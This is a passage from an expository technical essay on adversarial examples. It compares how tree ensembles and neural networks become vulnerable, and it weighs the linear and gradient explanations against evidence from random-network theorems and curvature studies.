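# What vulnerable tree ensembles imply for linear and gradient explanations of adversarial examples

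## Adversarial distance and tree ensembles: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, mislabel it. The best-known cases come from neural networks that recognise images. For almost any picture that such a network labels correctly, an attacker can find a negligible change that alters the label. Adversarial examples matter in practice because spammers, for instance, look for easy edits that get a message past a filter. They are also puzzling, because a model that has learned a task well should change its answer only when the input changes a good deal. A tiny change that flips the answer therefore points to a defect in what the model has learned, and there are several competing explanations for it.

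Most of these explanations came from work on neural networks. Random forests and boosted trees work very differently, but they are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### How small is a small change?

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, put the search for an adversarial example as a minimisation. For a classifier $c$, an input $x$ and a measure of distance $d$, the task is to find

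$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

The value of this minimum is the adversarial distance of $x$, the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. The formula does not use the true class, so experimenters start from inputs that the model classifies correctly. A changed decision is then an error, provided the change is too small to turn the input into a real member of the other class. People have to judge whether the change is that small. Kantchelian and colleagues tested models on telling a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6, and judged that altering 28 of an image's 784 pixels could not make one digit look like the other.

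The choice of $d$ matters a great deal. Four measures recur in the literature, all of them functions of the differences $x'_i - x_i$ between the features of the two inputs (in an image, the pixels):

- ℓ∞ size: the largest change to any one feature, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$.
- ℓ2 size: the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$.
- ℓ1 size: the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|$.
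- ℓ0 size: the number of features that change at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, though everyone calls it one.)

Suppose a classifier has two features, both between 0 and 1. It labels an input positive if $x_1 \geq 0.6$, or if both $x_1 \geq 0.3$ and $x_2 \geq 0.4$, and negative otherwise. The input $(0, 0)$ is negative. An attacker can make it positive with the smallest change by moving it to either $(0.6, 0)$ or $(0.3, 0.4)$, depending on how distance is measured.

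| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to (0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Move to (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Adversarial distance | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The same input has four adversarial distances, one for each norm, and the nearest adversarial example also depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 it changes both features, while under ℓ1 and ℓ0 it changes only one. The measures differ more when there are more features. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ1 size of 78.4. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model is easy to fool unless they know which norm it uses.

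### One tree, then many

The classifier in the example is a decision tree. A tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, until the input arrives at a leaf, which holds a number:

```
x1 < 0.3 ?
├─ yes: score -2
└─ no:  x1 < 0.6 ?
        ├─ yes: x2 < 0.4 ?
        │       ├─ yes: score -1
        │       └─ no:  score +2
        └─ no:  score +1
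```

The number is the score, and its sign gives the decision. Each leaf corresponds to a rectangular region of the input space, here one of four boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, wrote a tree as $h(x) = \sum_j b_j \, 1(x \in R_j)$, where the $R_j$ are non-overlapping boxes that cover the whole space and $b_j$ is the tree's constant output in $R_j$.

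A learning algorithm picks the tests greedily. At the top of the tree, it tries splits on different features and thresholds, measures how mixed the classes would be on each side, and keeps the split that leaves them least mixed. A common measure, the Gini impurity, is 0.5 for an even mixture of two classes and 0 for a group with only one. The algorithm then repeats the search within each side and stops at a depth limit or when too few examples remain.

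Single trees are not very accurate, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble, which sums or averages their outputs. There are two main ways to build one.

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and chose each node's split from a small random group of features. The trees then vote. Breiman showed that a forest's error has an upper bound that falls as the individual trees become more accurate and their mistakes less correlated. Both kinds of random sampling help keep that correlation low. On a zip-code dataset with ten classes, the forest had an estimated error of 6.3 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for individual trees. If each tree votes −1 or +1, the average vote is the forest's score. Forests in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, instead average the class probabilities in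 the leaves, according to its *Ensemble methods* documentation.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. The procedure needs a loss, a function $L(y, F)$ that is large when the score $F$ disagrees with the true label $y$. For two classes, with $y$ equal to −1 or +1, Friedman used $L = \log(1 + e^{-2yF})$. At each round the algorithm does the following:

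1. It computes the current score $F(x_i)$ of every training example.
2. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that score and reverses the sign, which gives $2y_i / (1 + e^{2 y_i F(x_i)})$.
3. It fits a new tree to these numbers and adds the tree to the sum.

For a positive example, the number in the second step is about 1.76 if the current sum scores the example at −1, 1 if the score is 0, and only 0.04 if the score is +2. The new tree is therefore fitted mostly to the examples that the ensemble still gets wrong. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) described what became the standard software for the method. This version also uses the second derivative of the loss to set the leaf values. Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost.

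The smallest tree, a decision stump, has one split on one feature. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as $w_l + w_r \, 1(x_i \geq b)$, which outputs $w_l$ below the threshold $b$ and $w_l + w_r$ at or above it. A sum of stumps is an additive model, meaning its score is a sum of functions of one feature each. In deeper trees, the effect of one feature can depend on another. In the four-leaf tree, for example, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5 has no effect when $x_1$ is 0.1 but flips the decision when $x_1$ is 0.4.

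### A score with no slope

Scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* describes a tree's predictions as "neither smooth nor continuous". They are piecewise constant, which means they are flat within each box and jump at the border. Adding trees does not change this. Suppose that boosting adds to the four-leaf tree a stump that outputs −0.5 where $x_2 < 0.2$ and +0.5 elsewhere. The box $x_1 < 0.3$, where the score was −2, splits into two flat boxes with scores of −2.5 and −1.5. An ensemble with thousands of splits cuts the space into a very fine grid, but every test has the same result throughout a cell, so each tree's output is constant there. The boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues tested had 1,000 trees of depth 4, which allows up to 15,000 splits.

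It follows that the gradient of the score with respect to the input, the list of its slopes along each feature, is zero inside every box. On a threshold where the score jumps it does not exist. The gradient of the loss fares no better, because by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial F} \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j},$$

and the second factor is zero.

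The gradients in "gradient boosting" are the first factor, $\partial L / \partial F$, which measures how the loss would change if a training example's score changed while the example itself stayed fixed. Friedman called this optimisation in function space and pointed out that such a gradient exists only at the training points, so the algorithm has to fit a tree to it to generalise to other inputs. Chen and Guestrin likewise differentiate with respect to the previous round's prediction. Training never computes how the loss would respond to a change in $x$, so a boosted model can be trained with gradients and still have none that an attacker could follow.

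A zero gradient does not protect against adversarial examples, however. In the four-leaf tree, the score at $(0.29, 0.5)$ is −2 and the gradient is zero, but raising the first feature by 0.01 changes the score to +2.

### Exact distances and upper bounds

Researchers either compute the adversarial distance exactly or bound it from above. An exact distance comes with a proof that no smaller change would work, while an upper bound is the size of the smallest change that some attack found. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.6, the adversarial distance is at most 0.6, but a failed attack doesn't bound the distance. Starting from $(0, 0)$ in the example, an attack that alters one feature at a time would stop at $(0.6, 0)$ and report an ℓ∞ size of 0.6, which is 1.5 times the exact distance of 0.4. Andriushchenko and Hein make the same point about robust test error, the share of test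 inputs whose adversarial distance is at most some limit $\varepsilon$. An attack can only give a lower bound on this share.

Exact answers are possible for trees because every point within a box has the same score, so the attacker only needs to check the point nearest to $x$, which lies on the edge of the box. If that edge belongs to the neighbouring box, the attacker must step just past it, and Kantchelian and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 for this. For a single tree, the attacker can check the leaves one by one. For boosted stumps under ℓ∞, Andriushchenko and Hein use the additive form of the ensemble to find the worst change to each feature separately and add up the results. With $T$ stumps, this takes time of order $T \log T$.

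Ensembles of deeper trees are harder to analyze because the trees share features. One tree may give its lowest score only where $x_1 < 0.2$ and another only where $x_1 > 0.5$, and no input satisfies both. Adding up the lowest score each tree can reach within the permitted change may therefore give a total lower than any single input can produce. If that total still has the right sign, the input is provably safe, but otherwise the test is inconclusive. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input to which a given ensemble assigns a positive score is NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every ensemble is unlikely to exist.

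Their exact method uses a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each threshold test becomes an unknown that is 0 or 1, and each leaf gets an unknown that marks whether it is active. The constraints keep the tests consistent (an input with $x_1 < 0.3$ also has $x_1 < 0.6$), allow one active leaf per tree, and require the leaf values to add up to a score on the other side of zero. The distance is also easy to express, because a feature with $K$ thresholds has only $K + 1$ intervals and the smallest change needed to reach each one is fixed. The solver worked on ordinary forests and boosted trees, but on one model they had trained to resist attack, it had not finished after a day, which left only an upper bound on the distance.

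The same comparison gives exact distances for the ordinary tree ensembles and the linear models, but only upper bounds, found by gradient descent, for the neural network. This biases the comparison against the trees, because the network's true distances may be smaller than the reported ones. Some later work reports both exact distances and upper bounds for the same model. For example, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) includes tests of random forests with both Kantchelian's method and a separate attack by Cheng.

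### The puzzle

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes, one to each feature, add up to a large change in the score. A closely related explanation is that the loss has large gradients with respect to the input. A tree ensemble is discontinuous, and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Yet Kantchelian and colleagues found in their comparison that forests and boosted trees were the easiest models to fool in every norm, and they set this result against the linear hypothesis. Trees may fail for a different reason, in which case the linear explanation could still hold for networks. It is also possible that small changes can add up in a model made of steps, which would mean that linearity was never essential. Or the cause may have little to do with the type of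 model.

There are three rival accounts of that last possibility. The first, boundary proximity, is that training places the decision boundary closer to the data than the task requires. The second, based on concentration of measure, is that in some high-dimensional distributions almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability, including the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The third is that data contain non-robust features, properties that predict the label on ordinary inputs but that a small change can reverse, and that a model trained for accuracy will use them.

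## The linear explanation and how it fares in neural networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks fail on these examples because they are too linear. Researchers had first suspected nearly the opposite, that deep networks were too nonlinear. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that wrong answers might lie in tiny pockets scattered through the input space. Each pocket would be too improbable to turn up in a test set, yet there would be one near every ordinary input, much as there is a rational number near every real number.

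### The argument of 2014

The argument starts from a linear model, whose score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant.

1. Features have limited precision. A digital image usually stores each pixel in 8 bits and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A sensible classifier should therefore ignore a change $\eta$ that moves every feature by less than this precision.
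2. In a linear model, the change $\eta$ adds $w \cdot \eta$ to the score.
3. Among all changes of ℓ∞ size $\varepsilon$, the one that raises the score most is $\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, which moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours. (The opposite change lowers the score most.) If there are $n$ features and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score grows by $\varepsilon m n$.
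4. The ℓ∞ size of this change does not depend on $n$, but its effect on the score does. With enough features, many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The model responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

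Take $n = 784$, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and let every weight be +0.05 or −0.05. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score then lowers it by $39.2\varepsilon$. Suppose an input has a score of 1.96. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the limit of pixel precision, the score falls by only 0.15 and the decision does not change. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 13 grey levels, the score falls by 1.96 and the input reaches the decision boundary. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.07, which is 1/28 as much.

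Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, mostly work in the nearly straight middle of the curve, because engineers tune them to stay there. If a whole network is close to linear around $x$, an attacker can treat the gradient of its training loss $J$ as though it were a weight vector and take a single step:

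$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the true label. This is the fast gradient sign method. On logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability, it finds the most damaging change exactly. On a network it works only as well as the linear approximation does.

### The adversarial distance of a linear model

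For a linear model, a formula gives the adversarial distance. Hölder's inequality states that $|w \cdot \eta| \leq \|w\|_q \|\eta\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some $\eta$ always makes the two sides equal. An attacker who wants to bring the score to zero needs $|w \cdot \eta| = |f(x)|$, so the smallest sufficient change has size $|f(x)| / \|w\|_q$. The norm that measures the weights is the dual of the norm that measures the change:

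- ℓ∞ distance: $|f(x)| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.
- ℓ2 distance: $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.
- ℓ1 distance: $|f(x)| / \|w\|_\infty$, where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute weight.

These formulas ignore the limits on pixel values and the tiny extra step needed to cross the boundary. The table below gives their results for the model above and for a second model with the same score of 1.96 but only four non-zero weights.

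| | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of ±0.05 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 39.2 |
| 4 weights of ±0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1.4, so the models are equally easy to fool under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the model with 784 small weights is 14 times easier to fool, and under ℓ1 it is 14 times harder. The argument from $\varepsilon m n$ therefore applies mainly to ℓ∞ and to models that spread their weight over many features.

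Without a limit on pixel values, an attacker could always flip the decision by changing one pixel enough, so the ℓ0 distance has no useful formula of this kind. If no pixel can move by more than 1, the attacker needs to change at least 40 pixels to fool the first model and at least 3 to fool the second. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, make the general point for a linear model with $d$ features between −1 and 1, weights no larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$ and a score of at least 1. To flip this model's decision by changing only a few features, an attacker must move at least one of them by an amount of order $\sqrt{d}$. With 784 pixels, an attacker who changes a single pixel must move it by at least 28, but the distance from −1 to 1 is only 2.

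### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method on several classifiers. Most of the tests used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Others used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The softmax classifier extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its wrong answer.

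| | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, far above the pixel precision in the first step of the argument. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it separately, on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to tolerate changes of this size, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. Their photographic example fits the first step better, because they fooled GoogLeNet, an image network, with a change of 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

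They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for linearity. This evidence is fairly weak, because a single step in the gradient's direction can also cross the boundary of a curved function. They also traced a maxout network's scores for one digit as $\varepsilon$ increased. The scores rose and fell in long straight pieces, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This counts against the pockets theory, under which a slightly longer step should often land back on a correct answer. Averaging networks might have helped if each had different weaknesses, but it helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1 percent of the examples made to fool the whole ensemble.

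Goodfellow and colleagues used the radial basis function (RBF) network to show how a less linear model would behave. Each of its units responds strongly only near one point, so the network's confidence falls as the input moves away from those points. Its average confidence was 60.6 percent on ordinary test images but 1.2 percent on the adversarial examples it got wrong, and they therefore called such networks "naturally immune". However, adversarial distance depends only on the model's decision, and the RBF network still got more than half the altered digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that RBF units generalise poorly, so some of those errors may have had little to do with the attack.

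Their last evidence was that different models often make the same mistakes. If networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, then an adversarial example made for one should fool another, and both should give the same wrong answer. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3 percent.

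The gap between the two figures fits the linear explanation. But 54.3 percent is also high, since the RBF network would have agreed only about 11 percent of the time if it had picked among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network has a strong linear component of its own, though they claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the agreement. The agreement could instead come from the data, since some wrong digits may be more plausible than others for any model.

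### Three readings of the claim

The linear explanation can be read in three ways, and evidence against one reading may leave the others standing.

- Sufficiency: a model that behaves linearly in many dimensions will have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues state this outright. A high-dimensional linear model without adversarial examples would refute it.
- Main cause: neural networks are vulnerable mostly because they are nearly linear. This is also an explicit claim of the 2014 paper. It would fail if networks turned out to be far from linear over the distances that matter, or if making them less linear did not make them more robust.
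- Necessity: only models that behave linearly are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues never quite assert this, though they come close when they present nonlinear models such as RBF networks as resistant. A single clear case of a vulnerable nonlinear model would refute it.

Tree ensembles most directly challenge the reading that linearity is necessary for adversarial examples, because their scores are piecewise constant. Experiments on neural networks are mainly relevant to the other two readings.

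### Does dimension help the attacker?

The sufficiency reading depends on the fourth step, where the effect of a small change grows with the number of features. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of an ordinary input grows too, because $w \cdot x$ is also a sum of $n$ terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as $n$ increases, the ratio between the two sums stays constant, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra features.

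Tanay and Griffin tested this with a linear support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves as wide a gap as it can between its boundary and the training examples. They trained one to tell 3s from 7s in the original 28-by-28 images and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added to both sets. The second task has about 51 times as many features, yet both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent. To get 99 percent of the test digits misclassified, they needed a change of ℓ2 size 4.6 in the small images and 31 in the large ones. Since the ℓ2 size of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, this is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked much the same at either resolution.

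The experiment shows that more features do not always help the attacker. They still can, depending on how far the terms of $w \cdot x$ cancel. Suppose all $n$ weights have magnitude $m$ and all features have magnitude 1. If the signs of the features are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the terms mostly cancel and the score is typically about $m\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by $\|w\|_1 = mn$ gives an ℓ∞ distance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for 784 features and 0.005 for 40,000. If the signs instead match more often than not, so that a fixed share $c$ of the terms is left after cancellation, the score is $cmn$ and the ℓ∞ distance is $c$, however many features there are. Enlarged digits resemble this second case because an interpolated pixel mostly repeats the evidence of its neighbours, so the added pixels raise the score in proportion to how much they let the attacker lower it.

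The 2014 argument therefore also needs the premise that the model's correct decisions rest on a weak agreement between many weights and many features. Tanay and Griffin built a problem where this premise fails. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, an ℓ∞ change of about 0.5. People would also see such an image as halfway between the classes, so it isn't an adversarial example.

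This linear model has 10,000 features and no adversarial examples, which refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' explicit claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient. The half-noise images are consistent with a weaker claim in the same paper, that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples if it has enough features, but this claim gives no way to tell which linear models will have them. Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data, is a version of boundary proximity.

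They also doubted that linear models and deep networks fail in the same way. The changes that fool a linear model on MNIST are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like fine-grained noise. In the 2014 experiments, the change to the MNIST digits was about 64 times larger, as a share of the pixel range, than the change to the photograph. The higher resolution of photographs does not explain this gap, so we can learn little from a linear classifier's failures on MNIST about why invisible changes fool deep networks.

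### Random networks

The best support for the linear explanation in networks comes from a series of theorems about networks with random weights, all of which measure distance with the ℓ2 norm. Random weights make the terms of the score largely cancel, which favours an attacker. Let $x$ have $d$ features and length $\sqrt{d}$, and let $w$ be a random vector of length about 1. The score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ is then typically about 1, so the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, is also about 1. The attacker therefore needs to move the input by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, which is 1/28 for 784 features.

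A network's gradient changes from place to place, so the same calculation works only if it changes little along the way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the following bound on the error of the linear approximation after a step $u$:

$$\left| f(x+u) - f(x) - u \cdot \nabla f(x) \right| \;\leq\; \|u\| \, \sup_{\|v\| \leq \|u\|} \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\|.$$

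If the gradient hardly changes within a distance of about $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, a step of roughly that length flips the sign of the score.

Daniely and Schacham proved the first of these theorems in 2020, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input $x$, with probability approaching 1 as the dimensions grow, an attacker who keeps following the gradient will flip the decision within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that the gradient stays above a minimum size throughout a ball around $x$. Following it must therefore keep changing the score even if its direction changes on the way, so the proof does not need the network to be nearly linear.

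Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, came closer to the original claim. They studied networks with a single layer of $k$ hidden units, each of which applies a fixed function $\psi$ to a randomly weighted sum of the features. The score is the sum of the units' outputs, each given a random sign, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, the score and the length of its gradient are both of constant order. If $\psi$ is smooth, the second derivative of the score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. A step of constant length therefore barely changes the gradient, and one step is enough to flip the decision. A ReLU has a kink where the second derivative does not exist, so for ReLU networks they bounded the change in the gradient directly. They regard their theorems as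 a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

Two later papers removed many of the restrictions. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of response functions. They also showed that the network needs to be nearly linear only along the gradient's direction. Their theorem for two-layer networks still requires a continuous response function, which excludes units that jump between values as trees do.

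Random weights alone, however, do not make a network vulnerable. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension computes an almost constant function, so its inputs have no adversarial examples nearby.

All of these theorems describe untrained networks, whose labels are arbitrary, and training might change the geometry completely. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate even digits from odd ones, scaled the images to length 28, and used gradient descent to look for adversarial examples for 1,000 of them. For most images they found one at a distance of a few units. This roughly matches the distance in the theory, but it does not show that near-linearity was responsible.

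*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training itself can favour vulnerable networks. In certain settings, gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network leads to a non-robust solution even though a robust one would classify the training set just as well. Montanari and Wu report that the result covers training sets of at most $\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. For MNIST's 784-pixel images, that would be 28 examples, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 60,000.

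### Trained networks along the line of attack

Researchers can measure whether trained networks are nearly linear. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions and bends at the borders, where a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that follows a straight line through the input space and finds every border the line crosses. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to the line from an image to a successful adversarial version made with the fast gradient sign method.

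The line crossed many borders, whereas it would have crossed none if both images lay in the same linear region. It also crossed more borders than a line of the same length in a random direction. Among normally trained networks on one of the two image datasets, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

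The number of linear regions along the line is not enough to show that the network is far from linear, because a function can have hundreds of tiny bends and still be almost straight. The linear explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in those regions. They differed by more than 250 percent on average.

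This result is more serious, but it tests a stricter condition than the argument requires. The attack depends on how fast the score changes along the direction of attack. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the start and $(1, 2.5)$ further on. It has changed by 250 percent of its original length, but the slope along the first axis is still exactly 1, so a step in that direction changes the score by the amount the linear approximation predicts. Montanari and Wu's proof uses this weaker kind of linearity. The measurements therefore rule out a version of the explanation in which the whole gradient stays nearly constant. A test of the weaker version would compare the actual change in score along the direction of attack with the change calculated from the gradient at the starting point.

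In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity in a controlled experiment. They trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, on the view that smaller weights make a model less linear. They then attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method. The networks differed clearly in confidence, but their accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so Li and colleagues could not conclude that linearity caused the loss of accuracy.

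Weight decay is a doubtful stand-in for linearity, though, since a linear model is equally linear with small or large weights. Doubling all the weights and the constant of a linear model doubles both $|f(x)|$ and $\|w\|$, so the adversarial distance stays the same and only the confidence rises. For a logistic model with a score of 1.96, it rises from 88 to 98 percent. Rescaling alone would thus produce much the same pattern that Li and colleagues found, so their experiment is weak evidence for or against the main-cause reading.

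### Robust networks are often straighter

A finding from adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary inputs, is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this training to help by using a deep network's capacity for nonlinear behaviour. They described a tension between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. If they were right, robust networks should be less linear than ordinary ones.

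Near the data, however, networks trained for robustness seem to be more linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss, meaning the rate at which its gradient changes as the input moves, and makes networks much more linear around the data. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces along lines of the same length and found up to five times fewer in networks trained for robustness. They left open whether the greater linearity causes the robustness or only accompanies it.

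Experiments that impose straightness directly suggest that it does contribute. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a penalty on curvature to ordinary training and obtained robustness on a par with adversarial training. Another way to do this is to penalise the error of the linear approximation itself. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) defines this error for a loss $\ell$ and a change $\delta$ as

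$$\xi = \left| \ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x) \right|.$$

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that training for local linearity gave the best robustness reported up to then on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and took a fifth of the time of regular adversarial training. The response function of the individual units also affects robustness. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that functions with low curvature largely prevented the loss of robustness on new data that often occurs during adversarial training.

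Curvature can reduce the distance an attacker must move. Suppose that the loss near an input rises with an initial slope of 1 and that the decision changes once the loss has risen by 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker must move a distance of 1. If it also curves upward with a second derivative of 4, the rise after a distance $r$ is $r + 2r^2$, and the attacker needs to move only 0.5. Curvature can also mask a weakness during training, because a network whose loss bends sharply can resist a single-step attack while adversarial examples remain close by. Goodfellow and colleagues cut their maxout network's error on examples from the single-step fast gradient sign method from 89.4 to 17.9 percent by training on such examples. According to Bubeck and colleagues, later work fooled networks of this kind with attacks that take several steps and recompute the gradient each time.

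A defender of the linear explanation can answer that the robust networks are close to linear only near the data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example and still give different outputs for different examples. A deep network can, but its output has to change nonlinearly between the examples. Robust networks may therefore be close to linear around each input and strongly nonlinear over longer distances, which is partly what Goodfellow and colleagues argued for in 2014.

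This answer saves the argument, but only if near-linearity over small distances does not distinguish vulnerable networks from robust ones. The formula for linear models already implied this. The two models in the earlier table are both perfectly linear, yet one has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 and the other 0.7. They differ in the sum of their absolute weights relative to the score, and so in how steeply the score can fall when every feature changes at once. In a network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, so the main-cause reading has to require gradients that are large as well as nearly constant over small distances.

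## Gradients as a cause and gradients as a means of search

Gradients appear in two different claims about adversarial examples. According to the gradient explanation, a large gradient of the loss with respect to the input causes a model's vulnerability, because a small step then changes the loss a great deal. The second claim is that gradients speed up the search for adversarial examples, because an attacker who can compute the gradient knows which way to move each feature. The two claims are easy to confuse in neural networks, where an attacker can use the same calculation to choose a step and estimate its effect. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so they help distinguish the two claims.

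### The first-order estimate

Take an input $x$ with a known label and let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on it. A small enough change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta \cdot \nabla L(x)$, so the gradient plays the part that the weights play in a linear model. The most damaging change of ℓ∞ size $\varepsilon$ is then the fast gradient sign step, which adds $\varepsilon \, |\partial L / \partial x_i|$ to the loss for each feature. In total,

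$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \left[ L(x+\delta) - L(x) \right] \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla L(x)\|_1.$$

For other norms, the dual norm of the gradient replaces $\|\cdot\|_1$.

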